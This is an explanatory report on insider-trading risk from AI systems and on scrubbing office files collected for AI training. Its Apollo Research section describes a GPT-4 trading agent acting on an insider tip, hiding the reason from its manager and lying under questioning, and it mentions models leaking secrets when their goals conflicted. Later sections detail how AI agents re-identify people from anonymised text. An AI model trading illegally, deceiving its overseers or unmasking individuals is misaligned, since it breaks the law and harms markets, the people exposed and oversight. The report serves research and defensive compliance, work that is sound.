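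The case for allowing some trading on non-public information is that it gives people a reason to do research, which makes share prices more accurate. Most investors are better off trading at prices that reflect how companies are doing. A strict ban would also be hard to apply, because even a conversation with a shop manager is non-public.

Gesmer Updegrove worries that models can produce insights equivalent to insider knowledge without receiving MNPI. Under the mosaic theory, good analysts usually do the same, and a legal problem arises only if one of the inputs was tainted. EU law similarly doesn't treat research based on public data as inside information just because it is good, but it gives less clear protection to analysis that includes non-public information.

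AI makes accidental use of material non-public information more likely. An analyst who combines 20 facts can consider where each came from. If a model combines 10,000 and one in 1,000 is material and confidential, it has used ten that it shouldn't have. Reasonable people also disagree about what is material, as Michael and colleagues point out, and a licence may restrict the use of data that is not material. The practical time to check is therefore before the data goes into the model, when somebody can read the contract that came with it.

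A restricted list that names only Calder and Ashby may also be too short. Matthew Panuwat worked for a biopharmaceutical company and learned that Pfizer was about to buy it. He bought options in another company in the same field, whose value rose on the news, and the SEC won its case against him in 2024 on a theory called shadow trading. Somebody who knew about Heron could do the same with another small food company, and a model with market data is well suited to finding related companies. Confidentiality agreements may go further and forbid using deal information for any financial benefit.

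### Apollo Research's simulated trader

If a model can follow instructions, a firm might simply tell it not to trade on inside information. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation in Britain, tested this in 2023 with GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Manabat describes the design. GPT-4 acted as an agent managing a stock portfolio for a financial firm, with tools to look up shares, make trades and send messages. The researchers then put it under pressure in three ways:

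1. A manager emailed that the company was doing badly and needed better results.
2. The agent searched for low-risk and medium-risk trades and failed to find good ones.
3. A colleague predicted a general fall in the market.

Next, an employee gave the agent a tip about an unannounced merger, and the agent was told that trading on it was not allowed. The researchers recorded whether the agent traded, how it explained the trade in its report to the manager, and what it said when the manager asked directly whether it had known about the merger.

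GPT-4 traded on the insider tip in about 75% of runs. When it did, it hid the real reason from its manager about 90% of the time. If it had hidden the reason, it kept up the lie under direct questioning about 90% of the time. At those rates, about 75 of 100 runs would include an illegal trade, 68 a false report and 61 a false denial. In its written reasoning before acting, the model usually described the trade as illegal or unethical and then justified it.

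Apollo also found that telling the model not to break the law reduced the trades, and forbidding insider trading by name reduced them more, but neither instruction eliminated them.

The experiment doesn't show how often trading agents would do this at work. The researchers designed the situation to produce misconduct, used one story, and tested a model that is now several generations old. Apollo researchers reproduced the scenario in 2025 with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and it also concealed insider trading. They were collecting examples of deception to test a lie detector, so their work is better evidence that the behaviour isn't limited to GPT-4 than of how common it is. The same year, Anthropic put 16 models from several developers in fictional companies, and many leaked confidential blueprints to a competitor at least some of the time when their goals conflicted with the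 company's. Neither experiment measures how often the strongest models of late 2026 would act on a merger tip, and Michael and colleagues say newer models may be less likely to.

Even a low rate of illegal trades would matter to a firm that relied on instructions alone. If an agent given a good instruction still had a 1% chance of trading illegally on each usable tip, and it received 50 such tips in a year, the chance of at least one illegal trade would be about 40%.

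Software can refuse any order for a security on the restricted list, whatever the model's reasons. But the list probably wouldn't have stopped GPT-4, because the tip came informally from a colleague and compliance wouldn't have known about it. Human approval would also have been a weak safeguard, since GPT-4 would have given the manager a plausible false explanation. Manabat points out that the researchers knew which trade to look at because they had planted the tip, while a real supervisor wouldn't have known where to look.

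Controlling what reaches the agent is more dependable. A trading agent that can't read staff chat won't receive a tip there, but it also misses colleagues' legitimate comments on the market. If the firm lets it read messages, an investigator can use a complete log of them to find the tip afterwards without relying on the agent's own account.

### Who has the guilty knowledge

Insider trading requires intent, and lawyers disagree about where to find it when a model makes the decision.

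According to Michael and colleagues, a firm is at risk if employees designed, supplied or supervised an AI system while knowing, or deliberately avoiding knowing, that it could use MNPI in breach of a duty. A court may then attribute those employees' knowledge to the firm, and nobody has to show that the system "knew" anything. Regulators would ask who approved the data sources, who set the permissions and whether a person reviewed the output.

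Gesmer Updegrove goes further, arguing that a firm may be liable for trading with a model trained on MNPI even if no human ever looked at the data. It also describes a more ambitious, untested theory that the training itself is misuse. Manabat, by contrast, holds that existing law only arguably covers these risks, and that fear of prison or shame does not restrain an AI system as it does people.

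In three versions of the same mistake, the Heron folder ends up in the data for a model that buys Ashby shares.

- An engineer connects the folder knowing what it contains. Michael and colleagues' approach reaches the firm easily.
- A compliance officer warns that the folder may contain live deals, and the project leader decides not to look. Deliberate avoidance of the facts can count as knowledge, so the firm is still in trouble.
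- The folder arrives mislabelled after the firm has made reasonable checks, and nobody suspects. Under the ordinary elements there is no intent, so a fraud case should fail.

Gesmer Updegrove's broader claim matters mainly in the third version, where it is hard to reconcile with the requirement of intent. The public still has some protection when a broker-dealer or adviser is involved, because liability under Sections 15(g) and 204A depends on whether the controls were reasonable, not on what anybody knew. There may be a gap for firms outside those rules.

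Manabat favours a written AI policy, partly to give staff one clear set of rules, but notes that the policy can be used as evidence against the firm. In Panuwat's case, the judge used the company's insider-trading policy as evidence of the duty that Panuwat had breached. A firm that promises in writing to audit its models every month and then doesn't has created similar evidence against itself. Virtu's public statements about information barriers caused a similar problem.

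### What regulators have said about AI

Michael and colleagues write that no reported case has yet addressed insider trading by or through an AI model. The lack of cases is weak evidence that such trading hasn't happened. Virtu's alleged failings dated from 2018 and 2019, and the case ended in December 2025, so a case about AI systems from 2025 might not appear for years.

The SEC has no rule on AI and insider trading. In June 2025 it withdrew proposals on conflicts of interest in firms' use of predictive software, and it has since emphasised traditional kinds of insider-trading case, according to Manabat. But the law firm Willkie (2025) reports that the SEC's examiners, who inspect financial firms, included firms' policies on data-loss prevention and access controls in their priorities for fiscal 2026.

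The SEC's (2026) October announcement of its examination priorities for fiscal 2027 lists "super intelligence" among the emerging technologies to examine, but doesn't mention material non-public information. Hunter's (2026) *Six Takeaways From the SEC's 2027 Exam Priorities* explains that a September executive order told federal agencies to use that term for AI. The SEC's emphasis has moved from what firms claim about their AI to how they defend themselves against AI-enabled attacks such as faked voices. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that the SEC's enforcement chief named two kinds of AI-related fraud that the agency is watching for, neither of them insider trading: schemes that use AI to deceive people on social media, and companies' failure to properly disclose their own use of AI.

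The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, discussed the risks of AI agents for the first time in its annual report of December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). One of those risks, according to Mondaq's *FINRA Highlights Supervisory Risks and Use Cases for Agentic AI*, is that agents may inadvertently store, disclose or misuse sensitive information. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* creates no new requirements but reminds firms that FINRA's existing rules apply whatever technology they use. Duane Morris' *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (2026) reported in July that FINRA had not started formal rulemaking on AI but had told firms to expect more guidance and eventually rules.

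### Directors and draft filings

The people who see a company's confidential information first are often the hardest to cover with its software. An outside director may sit on several boards and read the papers on a personal tablet. If the director pastes a draft annual report into a chatbot on that tablet, the text never passes through the company's gateway. Reed Smith says it is already seeing such problems in practice, and advises directors and officers not to put draft filings, board papers or deal terms into any AI tool that the company hasn't approved.

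A company could put an approved assistant inside the secure website where directors already read their papers, so that summarising a 200-page draft there is easier than copying it elsewhere.

Reed Smith also advises removing names, prices and dates, and submitting only the relevant part of a document, but warns that the context can still identify the deal. If a director replaces the names in the Heron papers and writes that "Company A will offer £570 million for Company B, a listed maker of frozen meals", a reader could identify Ashby from a list of frozen-food companies and their share prices. Removing the price and the industry as well would hide the target better, but a model can't judge whether the offer is fair without them, so an approved tool is the only sensible choice for that question.

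The firm's advice on records is in tension with data minimisation. If AI output influences a filing or a board decision, the company may need to keep the prompt, the answer and any important revisions, and many consumer tools don't save every version. A company that has negotiated for its AI provider to delete everything must therefore keep its own copy. That copy is MNPI until the announcement, so it belongs in the deal's separate storage, with access limited to the same 20 people.

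Contracts and access lists also have to cover the outside firms that handle drafts. Law360's *Ex-SEC Filing Co. Staffer Gets 2 Years For Insider Trading* reports that a former employee of a company that helps others file documents with the SEC was sentenced to more than two years in prison. The employee and a colleague had used confidential information from work in a scheme that made nearly $2.4 million. The case did not involve AI, but the employer held other companies' unpublished filings as part of its ordinary business, as an AI provider does when directors send it their drafts.

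## Cleaning documents collected for AI training

Most of the leaks that DLP software is meant to stop are accidental. But AI developers also collect office documents deliberately, from people who worked on them and from companies that have closed. Somebody has to clean these files before a developer uses them, and the organisation whose secrets they contain is usually not involved.

### Why developers want office files

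Web pages usually show finished work and leave out the manager's vague request, the spreadsheet that needed correcting, and the argument over which version to send. An agent that prepares budgets must handle all of these. TechSpot points out that internal messages show how teams coordinate and settle unclear points, which is hard to learn from public text.

Developers use this material to build simulated workplaces, known as reinforcement learning gyms. An agent gets messages, files and a task, such as planning a colleague's birthday celebration. A program or a person scores the result, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. According to Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives*, Anthropic's leaders have discussed spending up to $1 billion on these gyms.

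### OpenAI's request to contractors

In January 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI and Handshake AI, which recruits people to produce training data, had asked contractors for work from past and current jobs. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* says the companies wanted the actual documents, spreadsheets, presentations, images and code repositories, not descriptions of them. Contractors had to pair each file with the original request, such as a manager's instruction. OpenAI preferred work that had taken hours or days.

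OpenAI told contractors to remove or anonymise personal information, confidential data and material non-public information, and pointed them to a ChatGPT-based tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" for help.

Reports differ on what the files were for. An internal document quoted by Wired says OpenAI was collecting tasks "so we can measure how well AI models perform" on them, which describes evaluation. Outlook Business mentions both training and evaluation, and Storyboard18 mentions only training. The purpose matters for memorisation, which happens only in training, but matters less for confidentiality because contributors hand over the file either way.

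The contributor is badly placed to decide what to remove. Suppose a consultant who has since left their consultancy built a workbook in 2025 for Northmoor, a ferry company that was thinking of closing a route. The consultant may no longer have the contract that defined what was confidential, and may not know whether the closure plan is still secret. Northmoor knows, but nobody tells it about the upload. The consultancy's DLP software can't check a file on a former employee's home computer. The consultant also has a reason to remove as little as possible, because OpenAI asked for complex work and a file without its detail looks simple.

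The instructions also have gaps. Their examples of MNPI are internal strategy and unreleased product details, so an accountant might not think to remove unpublished quarterly results. If the scrubbing tool reads the file itself, OpenAI receives the uncleaned version. And if a consultant had no right to keep a workbook after leaving, cleaning it doesn't make the upload proper.

Legal experts told Wired that the approach relies heavily on each contractor's judgement, and that scrubbing may miss information embedded in code or structured data. One of them, the intellectual property lawyer Evan Brown, thinks a lab that takes this approach puts itself at great risk, according to Awesome Capital's *OpenAI asks contractors to upload real work from past jobs* (2026). A company that asks for real files from contractors' past jobs should expect some to contain secrets, so a court might well ask how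 OpenAI checked, even though its written instructions would help it argue that it never wanted them. Wired said it was unclear what warranties or audits OpenAI and Handshake had in place.

### Archives of closed companies

Developers can also buy access to a whole company's records. SimpleClosure, which helps start-ups shut down, launched a service in April 2026 to license their source code, documents, emails and Slack messages.

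Forbes reported that SimpleClosure had processed nearly 100 such deals in a year, paying $10,000 to $100,000 per company. Futurism's *Whale Fall* puts the founders' total at over $1 million. If the total is close to $1 million, the average is only slightly above $10,000, so most sellers must have received close to the minimum.

In *For data asset buyers*, SimpleClosure promises to remove personal data, credentials and "other sensitive information" before sharing anything. Its examples of personal data are names, addresses and phone numbers. It doesn't mention clients' identities or trade secrets, although "other sensitive information" could include them. A client who relied on a start-up's promise of confidentiality may find that the start-up no longer exists.

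Marc Rotenberg, founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, objected to the sales on behalf of the people who wrote the messages. "It's not generic data. It's identifiable people," he told Forbes. The centre has written to the Senate Commerce Committee to urge closer Federal Trade Commission oversight of AI businesses.

The objection applies even if SimpleClosure removes every name. Anyone who learns which start-up an archive came from can look up its head of sales on LinkedIn and work out who wrote the messages from "PERSON-4, head of sales".

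### Cleaning one file

The Northmoor workbook and its covering report show what each step of a careful cleaning process removes and what it leaves behind.

Office files store properties such as the author's name, employer and editing dates. Software can delete these fields reliably, but it may leave a file name such as "Northmoor_closure_v7", or a formula that refers to another workbook by its full address on a consultancy's server, including the client's name. A Microsoft sensitivity label also stores a code for the organisation that applied it.

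A hidden sheet in a spreadsheet doesn't appear on screen but is still in the file. In August 2023 the Police Service of Northern Ireland answered a freedom-of-information request with a spreadsheet whose hidden sheet listed the surnames, initials, ranks and roles of more than 9,000 officers and staff.

Deleting a hidden sheet doesn't always delete its data, because a pivot table, Excel's tool for summarising rows, can keep a copy of the rows. Pasting a chart into a presentation can embed the whole workbook. In Word, text deleted with change tracking on stays in the file until someone accepts the deletion. A code repository keeps earlier versions of its files, so a password stays in the history after a developer removes it.

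The safest remedy is to copy only the visible text and values into a new file. But this also removes the formulas, which an agent needs to learn how to build a workbook.

**Names and client identities.** The table shows one sentence from the covering report after each further step.

| Step | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Original | Tamsin Rowe said Northmoor's Kelsay route, the only overnight freight service to the islands, lost £2.1 million after the mail contract ended. |
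| Mask personal names | PERSON-1 said Northmoor's Kelsay route, the only overnight freight service to the islands, lost £2.1 million after the mail contract ended. |
| Mask the client and places | PERSON-1 said COMPANY-1's PLACE-1 route, the only overnight freight service to the islands, lost £2.1 million after the mail contract ended. |
| Round the figure | PERSON-1 said COMPANY-1's PLACE-1 route, the only overnight freight service to the islands, lost about £2 million after the mail contract ended. |

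Anybody who lives on the islands would recognise the company in the last version.

Even the simplest of these steps is imperfect, because detectors miss some names. OpenAI has this problem with the ChatGPT conversations it gives outside contractors to review. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked documents and real prompts to show that these chats can include sensitive personal information. Tech Times UK reports that OpenAI acknowledges some may remain after anonymisation (*OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'*, 2026).

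Company names are also easy to guess from context. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, using transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with analysts. An NER model replaced names, dates and figures, about 19% of the text, with placeholders, but GPT-4o-mini could still name 66.9% of the companies. When a language model masked each transcript and, if necessary, reworded it, the share fell to 9.0%. The true share is probably higher, because the rewriting process used a similar guessing test to decide when to stop. A small private firm like Northmoor would probably be harder to identify, because models know far more about listed companies.

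**Figures.** Suppose the workbook gives Northmoor's 2024 revenue as £83.6 million and its costs as £76.9 million, which anybody can compare with published accounts. If the cleaner multiplied every amount by 1.7, giving £142.12 million and £130.73 million, the formulas would still work and the profit margin would still be 8%. But somebody who suspects that the company is Northmoor could divide each figure by the published one. Getting 1.7 both times would confirm the guess and let them recover every other amount in the workbook.

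Rounding to the nearest £10 million hides more, but it turns both figures into £80 million, and Northmoor's £6.7 million profit disappears.

**Human review.** A reviewer can catch a nickname or an obvious clue that software missed, but may not realise that a mention of an overnight freight service to certain islands identifies the only company that runs one. Reviewing an archive is also slow. SimpleClosure has analysed more than 3 billion tokens from about 100 companies, or about 30 million each. If that were all prose, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 1,500 hours per company. At $20 an hour, that would cost $30,000, roughly three times the average payout, so reviewers would have to rely on samples.

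### Naming people from cleaned text

Several recent experiments measured how often an AI agent can name the person behind a cleaned text. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, with some details redacted. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) examined the 125 interviews with scientists and used a model to pick out 24 that mentioned published work. An agent then searched the web for matching publications and rated its confidence in each. Li checked the strongest matches by hand and accepted six. Some were theses, which have only one author. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

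Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". A developer that buys a closed company's archive would struggle to say the same, because clients who emailed the company are unlikely to have agreed to have their emails sold. Li also warns that the risk grows as scientists publish work that was in progress when they were interviewed. Similarly, a press release about the closed ferry route would make Northmoor's old workbook much easier to match.

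In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could identify 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News from their posts. All of them had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers could check the results. A model summarised each person's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then an agent with web search tried to identify the person. It named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. The rate would be lower for cautious users, since people who link to their LinkedIn profiles aren't hiding. At the same price, trying to identify every employee in the archive of a 50-person start-up would cost at most $200.

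Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, ran a larger test that also compared cleaning methods. They collected public facts about 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum, had a model write a fictional interview with each one that hinted at those facts, and then removed names and other direct identifiers. The five best of 15 model set-ups each identified 47% to 48% of the people, although the researchers had blocked search results from the forum.

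Even with web search blocked, three models with downloadable weights identified 15% to 28% of the people from what they had learned in training. When the six strongest set-ups with web search rated their confidence as high or very high, they were right 89% to 97% of the time. Somebody who wanted to identify people in an archive could therefore discard the less confident answers without checking them.

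Wen and Li compared cleaning methods by further cleaning 143 interviews that at least one set-up had solved, then rerunning 12 set-ups on them.

| Further cleaning | Characters changed | Interviews identified, average of 12 set-ups |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 75.1% |
| Presidio masks named entities | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| A small model picks identifying passages to reword | 0.91% | 48.4% |
| Presidio masks named entities and a model rewords the text | 1.50% | 45.9% |
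| A small model picks identifying passages to delete | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| A model replaces true details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

After Presidio masked the interviews, at least one set-up still identified 85.3% of them. Presidio had little left to mask because the personal names were already gone, leaving ordinary wording such as a job description next to a project and a period of years.

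The averages understate the danger because an attacker can choose the best model. Kimi K3 still identified the person in 56.6% of the interviews with false details. Some models treated a false detail that contradicted the rest as a transcription error and kept the right answer. The method also used a list of true facts about each person, which people cleaning real documents often lack.

False details can also harm strangers. When a model's search results included the right person but the model chose wrongly, it usually named another specific individual. So if someone cleaning the document moves Northmoor's route to a different group of islands, the change might point a reader to a real competitor.

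The model that picks passages is more practical for a large archive, and it is small enough for an organisation to run itself. It learned to recognise passages that reveal people's identities by training on records of earlier attacks, including the agents' search queries.

Wen and Li also told the attacking models not to identify anybody, which cut the average to 21.6%. Such an instruction may help a provider that controls its model's instructions, but it doesn't protect against somebody who runs a downloadable model and writes their own instructions.

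### Keeping a cleaned file useful

The details that identify someone are often the ones that make a document useful. Li, Wen and Li (2026) studied this problem in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, using 53 of Anthropic's real interviews. They cleaned each interview in several ways, had agents try to identify the speaker, and tested how much of the content another model could still recover. They defined content as combinations of a fact about the speaker and something the speaker said, such as a teacher's worry about cheating.

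The table gives results for the strongest of the three attacking models, GPT-5.4-mini.

| Cleaning method | Speakers identified, out of 53 | Content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 40 | 95.6% |
| One request to a language model, with detailed instructions | 33 | 96.5% |
| One request to a language model, with brief instructions | 18 | 87.0% |
| An earlier tool that rewrites repeatedly | 12 | 66.3% |
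| Random word replacement, weakest setting | 10 | 59.3% |
| AURA, the researchers' own tool | 7 | 76.1% |
| Random word replacement, strictest setting | 0 | 0% |

Random word replacement uses differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much the output can depend on any one word of the original. At the strictest setting, it protected everyone but made the text unusable. Under the detailed instructions, the model had to protect the speaker and preserve specific content in one pass, and it kept nearly everything, including most of the clues to the speaker's identity.

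AURA separates finding the risky passages from rewriting them:

1. A model with web search lists the details that could identify the speaker.
2. A model rewrites the interview repeatedly while another tries to infer those details. Software compares the result with the original to find the passages that changed.
3. A model writes several replacements for those passages only. The software chooses the version that reveals least, and considers usefulness only to break a tie.

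AURA leaves the rest of the interview unchanged, which is probably why it kept more content than the earlier tool. The 53 speakers were also unusually easy to identify, because the researchers chose them from the 1,250 interviews after an agent had already identified them. Lighter cleaning might be enough for most of the other speakers.

Removing names, figures and other details from business files also makes them less useful. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini estimate from each earnings call how likely the company was to suffer a credit downgrade. In the original transcripts, a one-standard-deviation rise in that score went with a 6.1-percentage-point higher chance of an actual downgrade within a year. The figure fell to 4.7 points after masking and 4.9 after rewriting. Restoring only the figures and dates, or only the names of companies and people, recovered much more of the lost accuracy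 than restoring only places. In their example, a plan to lay off 10,000 employees is bad news at a struggling retailer but may be a sign of discipline at a profitable technology company, and a model can't tell the two companies apart if both are called "FIRM_1".

The rewriting method hid company names far better than masking did and lost no more of the useful signal. Better cleaning therefore doesn't always remove more detail, and a developer should compare methods on the task the files are for before choosing one.

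Developers could avoid the problem by inventing the files. Wen and Li asked 30 people to tell 50 of their model-written interviews from 50 real ones, and the judges were right 49.3% of the time, no better than guessing. But agents could identify the speakers from the facts about real people in those interviews, so a developer would have to invent the facts as well as the wording. An invented ferry company's records can't be matched to published accounts or embarrass former staff, but they contain only the mistakes and awkward requests that somebody thought to include.
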